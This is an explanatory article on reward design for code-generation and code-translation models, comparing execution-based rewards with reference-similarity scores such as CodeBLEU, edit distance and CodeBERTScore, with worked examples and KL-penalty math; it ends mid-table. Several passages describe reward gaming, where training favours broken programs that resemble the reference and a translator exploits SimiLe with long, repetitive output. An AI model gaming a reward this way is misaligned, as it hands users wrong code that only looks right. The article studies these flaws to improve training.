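# Training code generators on similarity to a reference: CodeBLEU, embedding scores and their limits

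## Why generated code is compared with a reference during training

A code generator is a language model that writes programs, either from a description in plain English or from an existing program in another programming language. Developers first train the model to imitate code that people have written. Many then add a second stage, in which the model writes programs, an automatic procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. One common procedure compares each program with a stored solution, called the reference, and gives higher scores to programs that resemble it more closely. Researchers disagree about whether to train on resemblance, since a program can resemble the reference and still compute the wrong answer.

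### One program in two languages

The disagreement is easiest to follow in code translation, which means rewriting a program in another language so that it still does the same thing. Organisations need to move old software into languages their staff can maintain, and doing this by hand is expensive. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent around $750 million and five years converting its platform from COBOL to Java.

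A small case is enough to show what a translator has to preserve. This Python function returns the smallest number in a list:

```python
def smallest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x < m:
            m = x
    return m
```

And this is a C++ translation of it:

```cpp
int smallest(const std::vector<int>& a) {
    int m = a[0];
    for (int x : a)
        if (x < m) m = x;
    return m;
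}
```

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same results and effects on every valid input. Given an empty list, the Python function stops with an error, while the C++ function's behaviour is undefined. Python integers also have no fixed maximum, while a C++ `int` on most machines can hold values only up to a little over two billion. So these two functions are equivalent only if the task rules out empty lists and very large numbers.

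Collections of such matched programs are called parallel data. When a training set stores the C++ function beside the Python one, the C++ function is the reference for that task. Parallel data is scarce because few people write the same program in two languages. Lachaux and colleagues trained their translator without parallel data. They built their test set of 852 functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same problem in several languages.

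A reference is only one of many correct answers. The single line `return *std::min_element(a.begin(), a.end());` does the same job as the loop but shares almost no text with it. Changing one character in the reference, `<` to `>`, produces a function that returns the largest number instead. Lachaux and colleagues found that 3.1% of their translations from C++ to Java were identical to the reference, while 60.9% returned the expected outputs. The second measure, which they called computational accuracy, checks whether the translation and the reference give the same outputs when run on the same inputs. A pass is strong evidence that the two are equivalent, but no finite set of inputs can prove it.

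### Training by reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt, here the Python function with a request to translate it, and sample several programs from the policy.
2. Give each program a number, the reward.
3. Adjust the policy so that programs with better rewards become more probable and programs with worse rewards less so.
4. Charge the policy for drift. This charge, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model that training started from.

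Over many prompts, the procedure tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_start )

where x is the prompt, y a program sampled from the policy π, r the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over programs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their starting probability. It is zero when nothing has changed. (Papers often call the starting model the "reference policy", which has nothing to do with the reference translation.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

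Three algorithms recur in work on code. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips each update to remove the benefit of moving the policy far in one step. In language-model training, it usually needs a second large network to predict the expected reward. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues, trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without a sampling loop. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.

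### Three places a reward can come from

For a translated program, the number in step 2 has three possible sources.

An execution-based reward comes from running the program on tests. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Shojaee, Jain and colleagues gave a reward of +1 to a program that passed every test, −0.3 to one that failed any test, −0.6 to one that crashed and −1 to one that did not compile.

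A reference-anchored reward measures how similar the generated program is to the reference. Some of these rewards measure surface similarity through overlap in tokens (the words and symbols of the code), edit distance or syntax structure. The usual example is CodeBLEU, a weighted mix of text, syntax and data-flow overlaps. Others use a monolingual semantic model, a neural network that scores how similar in meaning two programs in the same language are. The calculation uses neither the source program nor any tests.

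A reward for code translation can come from comparing the translation directly with the program it translates. In *Improving Code Translation with Syntax-Guided and Semantic-aware Preference Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that turns programs in either language into lists of numbers, called embeddings. They scored a translation by how closely its embedding pointed in the same direction as the source program's. This scoring needs no reference translation, although they used reference translations as examples of good matches when training the network.

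### Why developers reach for a reference

Running tests is the natural first choice for evaluating generated code. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend it for code translation whenever tests can check that the translated code behaves like the original. The reasons for comparing code with a reference instead are practical.

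The tests needed to check generated code often do not exist. XLCoST, the parallel collection on which Wu and colleagues trained, has between about 6,400 and 7,300 training programs for each pair of languages, with one example test per sample. A program can easily pass a single test by accident. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a translation of an array-minimum program passes because the first number in the test array happens to be the smallest, while a second translation, which correctly calls `min_element`, gets no credit because of a compilation error elsewhere. The shortage of tests is easing. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) automatically converted tests from one language to another and obtained verified programs in 25 languages.

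For work on whole software projects, the obstacle is the effort and storage needed to run the code. Someone has to install each project with the right version of every library it depends on, usually in a container (a sealed copy of a working system), and training needs a fresh container for each attempt. *SWE-World* (2026) describes this kind of training as "expensive and brittle". *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) puts container storage at 295 GB for SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks, and at 605 GB for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Its method avoids containers and cuts those figures to 13.5 GB and 89 GB, so this obstacle, too, is shrinking. References are still much easier to obtain. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gathered about 11 million accepted code changes from GitHub. Each records what a developer did, and a reward that compares text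 can use it without installing the project.

The remaining reason for comparing code with a reference is that pass/fail rewards are often zero for every sample in a group, even when tests are plentiful and easy to run. GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If one of four attempts passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO rescales to an advantage of +1.73 for the passing program and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A policy that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all sixteen attempts in a group about 72% of the time. Verma (2026) devotes a chapter of *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs on small budgets, to this "advantage collapse" and advises partial credit when the reward stays at zero.

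A similarity score almost never gives every attempt the same reward, so training can continue even when all the attempts fail their tests. Suppose four failing attempts have similarities to the reference of 0.82, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.40. GRPO converts these scores into advantages of +1.63, −0.06, −0.57 and −1.00. The danger is that the failing program most similar to the reference is reinforced nearly as strongly as a working program would be.

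Shojaee and colleagues judged the compiler's signal "too sparse" by itself, so they added two scores for structural overlap with the reference. *RLPF* (2026) addresses sparse rewards without a reference by grading failed programs on how far they get: −0.05 if the output contains no program, 0 if the program does not compile, +0.05 if it crashes and +0.10 if it runs and gives a wrong answer. This method requires a machine that can run the code, and it gives all wrong answers the same score.

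### The criticism

Wu and colleagues object to both kinds of reference-anchored reward. They consider text-based metrics such as CodeBLEU superficial because these metrics reward "lexical similarity over true functional equivalence". A monolingual semantic model may avoid this problem, since it can in principle recognise that the loop and the `min_element` line mean the same. But they object that it treats the reference as "a perfect and complete representation of the source semantics". They call the result a semantic bottleneck. Information about the source program reaches the reward only through the reference, so whatever the reference gets wrong or leaves out is lost. A better similarity model would not help, because the loss occurs before the comparison starts.

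Three claims follow from this, and each is open to test.

- **Resemblance over behaviour.** Training raises similarity to the reference without a matching rise in programs that work. The one-character slip from `<` to `>` would cost a policy very little.
- **Inherited mistakes.** The policy picks up errors in the reference. If the Python program must handle numbers above two billion and the stored C++ translation uses `int`, a faithful translation with a wider type scores below one that copies the flaw.
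- **Less variety.** Correct programs that differ from the reference lose out to those that follow it, so the policy's samples grow more alike. The KL penalty pulls the other way, which means that any loss should depend on β as well as on the reward.

Wu and colleagues give these three claims as reasons for building a source-anchored reward. Their experiments compare the accuracy of models trained with different rewards, which provides some evidence about the first claim but little about the other two.

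### The case for an imperfect score

A similarity reward can be useful in training if the higher-scoring attempts within a group are usually closer to a working program, even though resemblance does not guarantee correctness. Training adds up many small updates, and random errors among them tend to cancel. A similarity score also gives the policy some direction on problems it cannot yet solve, where it has the most to learn and a pass/fail reward gives it none. Comparing two texts takes very little compute, so training can cover far more problems with the same resources. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which scores a model's bug fix against the human-written one without running either, calls the approach promising for training at larger scale.

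The cleanest comparisons so far of graded and all-or-nothing rewards score programs by tests rather than by a reference, and their results differ on how much grading helps. *CodePivot* (2026) trains a model to translate from Python into other languages. Its best graded reward beat an all-or-nothing one by 4.11 percentage points, but a simpler reward that rose in proportion to test results was only 0.7 points better than all-or-nothing, so most of the gain came from how the grading was done.

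Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared a graded reward, the share of tests passed, with a strict pass/fail reward on three models. On their main model, the graded reward sped up early learning, but the final results were almost the same: 40.9% of single attempts passed, against 40.6% with pass/fail. With sixteen attempts per problem, the graded reward did worse, at 55.6% against 57.6%. It did give a denser signal, since 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal contained three or more distinct scores. In their analysis, this didn't help because the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force shortcut can pass most tests, and a program one small fix away from correct can fail many.

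That finding shows why the quality of the ranking matters. If even the share of tests passed, which measures behaviour, can mislead in this way, a similarity score needs to track progress towards working code, not just provide a dense signal.

Where tests exist but programs pass them too rarely, Masud and colleagues would keep the tests as the main reward and use similarity to fill the gaps. Where there are no tests, they accept similarity as a substitute, but not as evidence of correctness. They also warn against simply adding the two together. The reward used by Shojaee and colleagues, which adds the test result to two structural match scores between 0 and 1, illustrates the problem. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a program that fails a test but scores 0.95 on both matches receives −0.3 + 1.9 = 1.6. A program that passes every test but scores only 0.2 on both matches receives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4,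 so training will favour the broken program.

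## How the similarity scores are computed

The two structural scores that Shojaee and colleagues added to their test results are two of the four components of CodeBLEU. Ren, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *CodeBLEU* (2020) to evaluate code generators, not to train them. They wanted a measure less strict than exact match, which fails correct programs that differ from the reference, and easier to compute than running the programs, which requires a compiler and computing resources for every language. The common compromise at the time was BLEU, a score from natural-language translation that doesn't account for a program's structure or logic.

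### CodeBLEU's four parts

CodeBLEU keeps BLEU and adds three more scores to it:

CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df

Each part runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply by 100.

For each run length from one to four tokens, BLEU computes the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference. A run that occurs once in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct phrase adds no matches. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty for short candidates. The penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate's length c is no greater than the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

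BLEU_weight is the same calculation on single tokens, with each keyword of the language (`if`, `return`, `int`) counting five times as much as any other token.

Match_ast compares syntax trees. A parser turns a program into a tree in which, for example, an `if` statement is a node with a condition and a block of code beneath it. Ren and colleagues remove the names at the leaves of the tree and calculate the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate.

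Match_df compares the data flow of the candidate with that of the reference. Ren and colleagues took this representation from *GraphCodeBERT* (2020), a neural network for code. Data flow is a graph with a node for each appearance of a variable and an edge showing where its value comes from. An assignment `x = expr` adds an edge to `x` from every variable in `expr`. Ren and colleagues rename the variables var_0, var_1 and so on in order of appearance, ignore their positions, and calculate the share of the reference's data-flow entries that also occur in the candidate.

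Microsoft's evaluation program gives each part a weight of 0.25 by default. After trying seven settings, Ren and colleagues recommended weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, in the order of the formula, because the two structural parts agreed better with programmers' ratings on most of their tasks.

### A worked example

Take the Python function from the previous section as the reference:

```python
def smallest(a):
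    m = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x < m:
            m = x
    return m
```

We can compare the reference program with three candidates. The wrong-variable program ends in `return x`, so it returns the last number in the list. The wrong-comparison program has `>` in place of `<`, so it returns the largest. The `min` program is correct, and its whole body is `return min(a)`.

If every symbol counts as a token, the reference has 27 tokens. The wrong-variable program differs only in the last one, which spoils one run of each length. Its BLEU score is therefore

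(26/27 × 25/26 × 24/25 × 23/24)^(1/4) = (23/27)^(1/4) = 0.961.

The `min` program has 11 tokens. Its shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four tokens are 8/11, 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8, with a geometric mean of 0.496. Multiplying this by the penalty for shortness, e^(1 − 27/11) = 0.234, gives 0.116.

For the keyword-weighted part, the reference and the wrong-variable program each have five keywords with weight 5 and 22 other tokens with weight 1, for a total weight of 47. One ordinary token does not match, so the score is 46/47 = 0.979. The `min` program matches 16 of its 19 units of weight, and the penalty reduces its score to 0.197.

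The reference's syntax tree has 15 subtrees: the file, the function, its parameter list, three blocks, five statements and four expressions. The wrong-variable program contains all 15, because the two trees are identical once names are removed. The `min` program contains only one of them, the parameter list.

For data flow, the reference has one entry for each of the ten times a variable appears. In order, they are `a` (the input, so it has no source), `m` from `a`, `a` from `a`, `x` from `a`, `a` from `a`, `x` from `x`, `m` from `m`, `m` from `x`, `x` from `x`, and the returned `m` from `m`. "`m` from `m`" means that the value carries over from an earlier appearance. Returning `x` changes only the last entry, so nine of the ten match and the score is 0.9. The `min` program has only two entries, and both match, so it scores two out of ten, or 0.2.

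| | Wrong variable | Wrong comparison | `min` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.961 | 0.899 | 0.116 |
| Keyword-weighted match | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.197 |
| Syntax match | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.067 |
| Data-flow match | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.145 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.138 |

Both broken programs score above 0.95, and the correct one scores below 0.15. The recommended weights make this slightly worse because they move weight from tokens to structure. The program with the wrong comparison, which returns the largest number instead of the smallest, has a perfect structural score, so its overall score rises from 0.969 to 0.988.

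Before any KL penalty, the reward used by Shojaee and colleagues would be 1.6 for the wrong-variable program, which fails its tests, and 1.27 for the `min` program, which passes them.

This is a hard case for CodeBLEU, since few correct programs differ from their reference as much as a one-line library call differs from a loop. Different variable names lower the score much less. Ren and colleagues give a Java example in which the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. Its BLEU is 75.71 out of 100, but both structural parts are 100 and its CodeBLEU is 88.04. Another of their candidates has a missing brace, an undeclared variable and two wrong types, so it could not compile. It matches 13 of 21 subtrees and two of three data-flow entries, and its CodeBLEU is 69.73, against a BLEU of 75.43. CodeBLEU ranks these two candidates correctly, but nearly 70 out of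 100 is a high score for a program that cannot run.

### What data flow adds and what it misses

Ren and colleagues justify the data-flow part with a case similar to the wrong-variable program. A function computes the mean of an array, and the candidate has `return x` where the reference has `return y`. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100. Only the data flow differs, because the returned value comes from another variable.

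This improves on comparing text and syntax alone, but the effect on the final score is small because data-flow matching counts entries, and a wrong return value is one entry among many. In the ten-entry example above, it lowered the data-flow score by 0.1, which lowers CodeBLEU by 0.025 with equal weights. The reduction would be smaller in a longer function.

Many bugs leave the data-flow graph unchanged because it records which variables a value comes from but not what the program does with them. A copy of the extraction code on Hugging Face produces no entry for operators, so `<` and `>` give the same graph. The graph also omits the values of constants. Changing `a[0]` to `a[1]` in the reference makes the function crash on a one-item list, but all four component scores are the same as for the program with the wrong comparison.

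An example in the documentation of the `codebleu` package on PyPI shows how little the order of operands matters.

In the PyPI example, the reference returns `second + first` and the candidate, which uses different names throughout, returns `a + b`. Both structural parts are 1.0, BLEU is 0.104 and CodeBLEU is 0.554. The swapped order is harmless because addition gives the same result either way. If both programs subtracted instead, the candidate's answer would have the wrong sign, but every count behind the score would stay the same.

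Data-flow matching can also penalise harmless changes. Suppose a candidate copies the reference function but adds an unnecessary first line, `n = len(a)`. The new variable takes the name var_1, which pushes `m` to var_2 and `x` to var_3. When only variables are counted, seven of the reference's ten entries still match, some by accident. This correct program therefore gets 0.7 for data flow, less than the 0.9 given to the wrong-variable program.

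Extra code placed after a copy of the reference lowers the score much less. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that CodeBLEU is asymmetric, meaning that swapping the candidate and the reference changes the score. Both structural parts divide by the number of items in the reference, so extra items in the candidate do not lower either one. Adding a second, useless function below a perfect copy of `smallest` would leave 14 of 15 subtrees and all ten data-flow entries matched. Only the two token-based parts would fall much, and they make up a fifth of the total under the recommended weights.

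### How the software differs from the formula

The programs that compute CodeBLEU depart from its published definition in ways that affect the training reward. Microsoft's evaluator splits code into tokens at spaces, so `m=x` is one token and `m = x` is three. Formatting alone can therefore change the score unless the spacing is standardised first. Microsoft's syntax matcher counts a reference subtree as matched if it occurs anywhere in the candidate, so one candidate subtree can match several identical ones in the reference. Ren and colleagues' formula limits each candidate subtree to one match.

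The published formula and the package differ more on the keyword-weighted part. For the addition example, the formula gives 0.75 because it uses only single tokens, while the package gives 0.111. That score would result if the package applied the keyword weights to single tokens but still multiplied in the scores for runs of two, three and four tokens, as ordinary BLEU does. It is close to BLEU's 0.104, so with equal weights, half of CodeBLEU can come from two nearly identical measurements.

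References without variables cause another problem. When the reference has no data flow, the matching code, including a copy on Hugging Face, sets the data-flow score to zero and prints a warning that suggests ignoring that score, but nobody reads the warning during training. An exact copy of such a reference would score at most 0.75 with equal weights and 0.6 with the recommended ones.

CodeBLEU takes little compute and runs on an ordinary processor. It needs the reference, plus a parser and data-flow extractor for each language. Microsoft's evaluator covers seven languages but not C++, so work on translation into C++ needs an extended version.

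### Simpler comparisons of text

Some training methods use scores that need no parser. Python's standard `difflib` module finds the longest block that two sequences share, then repeats the search to the left and right of it. Its similarity ratio is 2M/T, where M is the number of matched elements and T is the combined length of the two sequences. Wei and colleagues used this ratio as the reward in SWE-RL.

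Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, converts it into a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Naik reasonably treats this as a measure of editing effort. For example, a programmer who knew where the bug was could repair the wrong-variable program with one keystroke.

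Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens two programs share, divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. It ignores token order and repetition.

TF-IDF gives each token a weight that grows with its frequency in the program and shrinks with its frequency across a collection of programs. Each program's weights form a vector, and the similarity of two programs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when the programs share no tokens.

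On the three candidates, with the same tokens as before, these scores are:

| | Wrong variable | Wrong comparison | `min` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `difflib` ratio | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.368 |
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.259 |
| Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.389 |
| Cosine of token counts | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.505 |

The last row gives every token the same rarity weight because real TF-IDF values depend on the collection. Jaccard gives the wrong-variable program a perfect score because the function already contains both `x` and `m`. Scores also depend on the unit being compared. Naik's version of Levenshtein similarity compares characters, and the wrong variable changes one character out of 94, so the program scores 0.989.

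All of these scores give credit for text that most programs share. *CrystalBLEU* (2022) notes that programming languages are wordier than natural languages and have stricter syntax, so even unrelated programs have many runs of tokens in common.

It removes the most common runs before calculating BLEU. TF-IDF has a similar effect because it gives common terms less weight. Neither helps with the three candidates here, where the problem is a rare but decisive difference.

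Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, combine text and structure in one reward. They compute a TF-IDF cosine over runs of one to three tokens, and a second cosine over features of the syntax tree: how often each node type occurs, how often each pair of types occurs as parent and child, and the tree's depth. The token cosine has a weight of 0.3 and the tree cosine 0.7. The wrong-variable program has the same tree features as the reference, so it would receive the full 0.7 for the tree. A changed comparison might lower the tree score, depending on the parser, because Python's own parser assigns `<` and `>` different node types. Ouyang and colleagues class this reward as needing little compute. It requires a reference solution but no execution, and it gives a continuous score.

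*Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* instead counts the edits that turn one syntax tree into the other. A small change deep in a program then adds only a few edits, whereas in CodeBLEU it prevents every subtree that contains it from matching.

### Similarity of meaning as a reward: the precedent in translation

Machine translation researchers had the same difficulty with BLEU before it was applied to code. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) observed that most work on training translation models towards a metric used BLEU. They objected that BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and often gives many different translations the same score, so it provides little information during training about which translation is better.

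Wieting and colleagues' replacement, SimiLe, compares meanings. It splits a sentence into pieces of words, looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each piece, and averages the vectors. The similarity of a translation to the reference is the cosine between their average vectors. Wieting and colleagues trained the vectors on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases, increasing the similarity within each pair and reducing each sentence's similarity to the closest non-paraphrase in a large batch.

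Similarity alone proved exploitable. In early experiments the translator learned to write long sentences, often with repeated words. Wieting and colleagues added a penalty for any difference in length from the reference:

SimiLe = (e^(1 − longer/shorter))^0.25 × similarity

"Beyond BLEU" takes eight candidate translations of each sentence and trains the model to lower the average of 1 − SimiLe, weighting each candidate by its probability. It combines this with ordinary training to reproduce the reference translation, partly because SimiLe does not measure fluency.

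Training with SimiLe as the reward raised German-to-English BLEU from 27.52 to 28.56, while training with BLEU itself as the reward raised it only to 27.92. Human judges gave the SimiLe-trained system the highest scores for Czech, German and Russian, but not for Turkish. The Turkish system was the weakest to begin with, and repetition remained a problem after training. Wieting and colleagues suspected that SimiLe needs a translator of some minimum quality to start from.

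Averaging vectors discards word order. Readers can usually work out the meaning of natural language from the words alone, but a program's behavior depends on the order of its tokens. The wrong-variable program shares 26 of its 27 tokens with the reference, so its average vector would be almost the same. A semantic score for code needs vectors that depend on what each token does in its position.

### CodeBERTScore

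In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) obtain such vectors from CodeBERT, a neural network trained to fill in hidden tokens in code. They adapted BERTScore, a metric for natural language, and trained a version of CodeBERT for each of five programming languages. The calculation has five steps.

1. Put the task description in front of the reference, and the same description in front of the candidate.
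2. Run each text through the network separately. Every token receives a vector that depends on the tokens around it, so `x` after `return` has a different vector from `x` after `for`.
3. Discard the vectors for the description and for punctuation, keeping arithmetic operators.
4. Compute the cosine between every remaining token of the candidate and every remaining token of the reference.
5. For each candidate token, take its best match in the reference, and average these values to get precision P. Do the same for each reference token to get recall R. Combine the two.

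Zhou and colleagues combine precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR/(P + R) or as F3 = 10PR/(9P + R), which gives recall more weight. With P = 0.9 and R = 0.6, F1 is 0.72 and F3 is 0.62. A candidate that leaves out part of the reference therefore scores lower under F3 than under F1.

This matching can pair tokens with no letters in common. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` both compute a square root, and the method aligns `sqrt` with `0.5`. In another, the reference searches a list and returns an item's position. BLEU scores a near copy that returns only whether the item is present higher than a correct version that loops by index, while CodeBERTScore ranks the correct version higher.

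Soft matching is risky because programs whose tokens are close in meaning may not be equivalent. For example, Zhou and colleagues present the Python calls `os.rmdir(folder)` and `shutil.rmtree(folder)` as two ways to delete a folder, but the first works only on an empty folder, while the second deletes the folder and everything in it.

The rule for discarding punctuation has a similar drawback. Taken literally, it removes `<` and `>`, because they are comparison operators, not arithmetic ones. Swapping one for the other can then affect the score only indirectly, through small shifts in the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

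CodeBERTScore is a partial exception to the semantic bottleneck because its input includes the task description, so some information about the task reaches the score without passing through the reference. But the description cannot correct a bad reference, because an exact copy of the reference produces the same vectors and receives the maximum score of 1 regardless of the task description.

CodeBERTScore values also cluster near the top of the scale. Randomly chosen, unrelated pairs of Java programs average 0.78, and pairs of C++ programs 0.76. Zhou and colleagues offer an optional rescaling, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average for the language. This makes the scores easier to read without changing the order of the candidates. It has no effect on GRPO, which already standardises the scores within each group. That standardisation can turn tiny differences between similar candidates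 into large advantages, whether or not the differences are meaningful.

Embedding scores take more computation than counting tokens. They require a graphics processor and one pass through the embedding network for each program. Training already requires such hardware, and the network is small compared with the model being trained, so scoring adds only a modest amount of time.

### One vector per program, or one rating

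Comparing meanings takes less computation if each whole program gets a single vector and the score is the cosine between the two. The reference's vector can be computed once and stored for the rest of training. But a single vector has to summarise everything the program does, and a one-character bug may not move it far. How far it moves depends on the examples used to train the network. Wu and colleagues addressed this for their source-anchored model by having a language model put subtle errors into correct translations, then training the network to push the damaged versions away. The same method could work for a network that compares programs in one language.

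Wu and colleagues also widen the gaps between high scores by converting each cosine c to log(c/(1 − c)) before standardising it within the group of candidates. Raising the cosine from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the converted score by about 0.70, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. This helps if the network's finest distinctions are reliable, but otherwise it amplifies the network's errors.

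The remaining method is to give a large language model the reference and the candidate and have it rate numerically how similar their behaviour is. This rating becomes the reward. *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation* includes similarity ratings from GPT models among the scores it compares. A capable model can take account of every operator and constant, and could recognise that `min(a)` and the loop do the same thing. It can also miss a bug, since it rates the programs without running them.

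Using such ratings in training creates two practical problems. First, a whole-number scale produces ties, and if every candidate in a group gets a 4 out of 5, the group gives GRPO no training signal, just as when every candidate fails its tests. Second, the ratings take more compute than CodeBERTScore, which needs one pass through a small network. A rating model is much larger and needs a further pass for each token it writes, including any reasoning before the number. With sixteen candidates for each of 7,000 training programs, one round over the data would take 112,000 ratings.

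## What follows from scoring against a reference alone

Nearly all of these scores, from token counts to ratings by a large language model, take only the generated program and the reference as inputs. CodeBERTScore also takes the task description. Some of the scores' faults come from this design and would remain under any formula. A little notation separates those faults from the ones a better formula could fix.

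### Two errors in one number

Let x be the source program, y the generated program and r the reference. R(y, r) is the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let eq(a, b) be 1 if programs a and b are functionally equivalent and 0 if they are not. The reward ought to equal eq(y, x), and it misses by

R(y, r) − eq(y, x) = [R(y, r) − eq(y, r)] + [eq(y, r) − eq(y, x)]

The two eq(y, r) terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The left bracket is the scoring error, the gap between similarity to the reference and equivalence to it. The right bracket is the reference error, which arises when the reference behaves differently from the source.

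Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make the same division for mathematics, where a stored answer can be wrong or the check against it can be faulty. They regard faulty checks as mostly fixable engineering problems and wrong answers as the lasting difficulty. That is less safe to assume for code. Comparing two numbers is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so some scoring error will always remain.

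If the reference is equivalent to the source, a program that matches one also matches the other, and the reference error is zero for every candidate. If it is not, the reference error is +1 for programs equivalent to the reference, −1 for programs equivalent to the source, and 0 for everything else. Take the array-minimum function again, and suppose that valid inputs run up to ten billion but the stored C++ translation uses `int`. The similarity scores here are invented:

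| Candidate | R | eq(y, r) | eq(y, x) | Scoring error | Reference error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference, with `int` | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1.00 |
| Same loop with a wider type | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | +0.95 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Wider type, but `>` for `<` | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | +0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |

The correct program, in the middle row, gets almost the right reward because two large errors cancel. A perfect equivalence checker would remove only the scoring error, so that program would get a reward of zero.

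### The semantic bottleneck, stated exactly

For a given output y, the reward depends only on r. Suppose two source programs behave differently but have the same stored reference. Every candidate then earns the same reward for both sources, although no program can be equivalent to both. No choice of R can fix this because, by the data-processing inequality, a quantity computed from r cannot contain more information about x than r does.

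Nothing in the reward Shojaee and colleagues used for code translation compared the translation with the source program. The syntax and data-flow terms depended on the output and the reference, and the compiler term depended on the output alone. The source appeared only in the KL penalty. Because the translation data had no unit tests, the compiler term was +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that did not.

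The bottleneck is a more limited problem than its name suggests. A reference that is equivalent to the source contains all the information about behaviour that the reward needs, so scoring against it loses nothing that matters. Wu and colleagues are right that such rewards treat the reference as perfect, but this assumption does no harm when the reference is correct. How much harm the bottleneck does therefore depends on how often references are wrong, which has to be measured.

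### Where training ends up

The effect of either error on the policy depends on the strength of the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the training objective given earlier expands to

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_start(y) ]

where both sums run over all possible programs. Define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π_start(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_start(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

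β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is each program's old probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. Wu and colleagues derive their training method from this standard result.

Dividing the formula for one program by the formula for another removes Z:

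π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π_start(a)/π_start(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this ratio. The relative probability of two outputs changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards, and a weaker penalty makes the effect larger. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes what follows when the reward is faulty. If two outputs start equally likely and the worse one gets the higher reward, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

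The ratio also shows that a more accurate comparison can do more damage when the reference is wrong. In the table above, the text score gives the overflowing copy 1.00 and the correct program 0.95. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the copy by exp(0.5), or about 1.6. A perfect equivalence checker would score them 1 and 0, so training would multiply the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000.

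### An invented example

Suppose the reference is correct and the policy can write only three programs, each with a starting probability of one third. Program A is a correct near copy of the reference and scores 0.95. Program B is a correct rewrite in a different style and scores 0.55. Program C is a near copy with a bug and scores 0.93. These numbers are made up, but the scores of the array-minimum candidates in the previous section were at least as misleading.

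| | Start | Similarity, β = 1 | Similarity, β = 0.1 | Similarity, β = 0.01 | Perfect pass/fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct near copy) | 33% | 38% | 54% | 88% | 50% |
| B (correct rewrite) | 33% | 25% | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| C (wrong near copy) | 33% | 37% | 45% | 12% | 0% |
| Correct in total | 67% | 63% | 55% | 88% | 100% |

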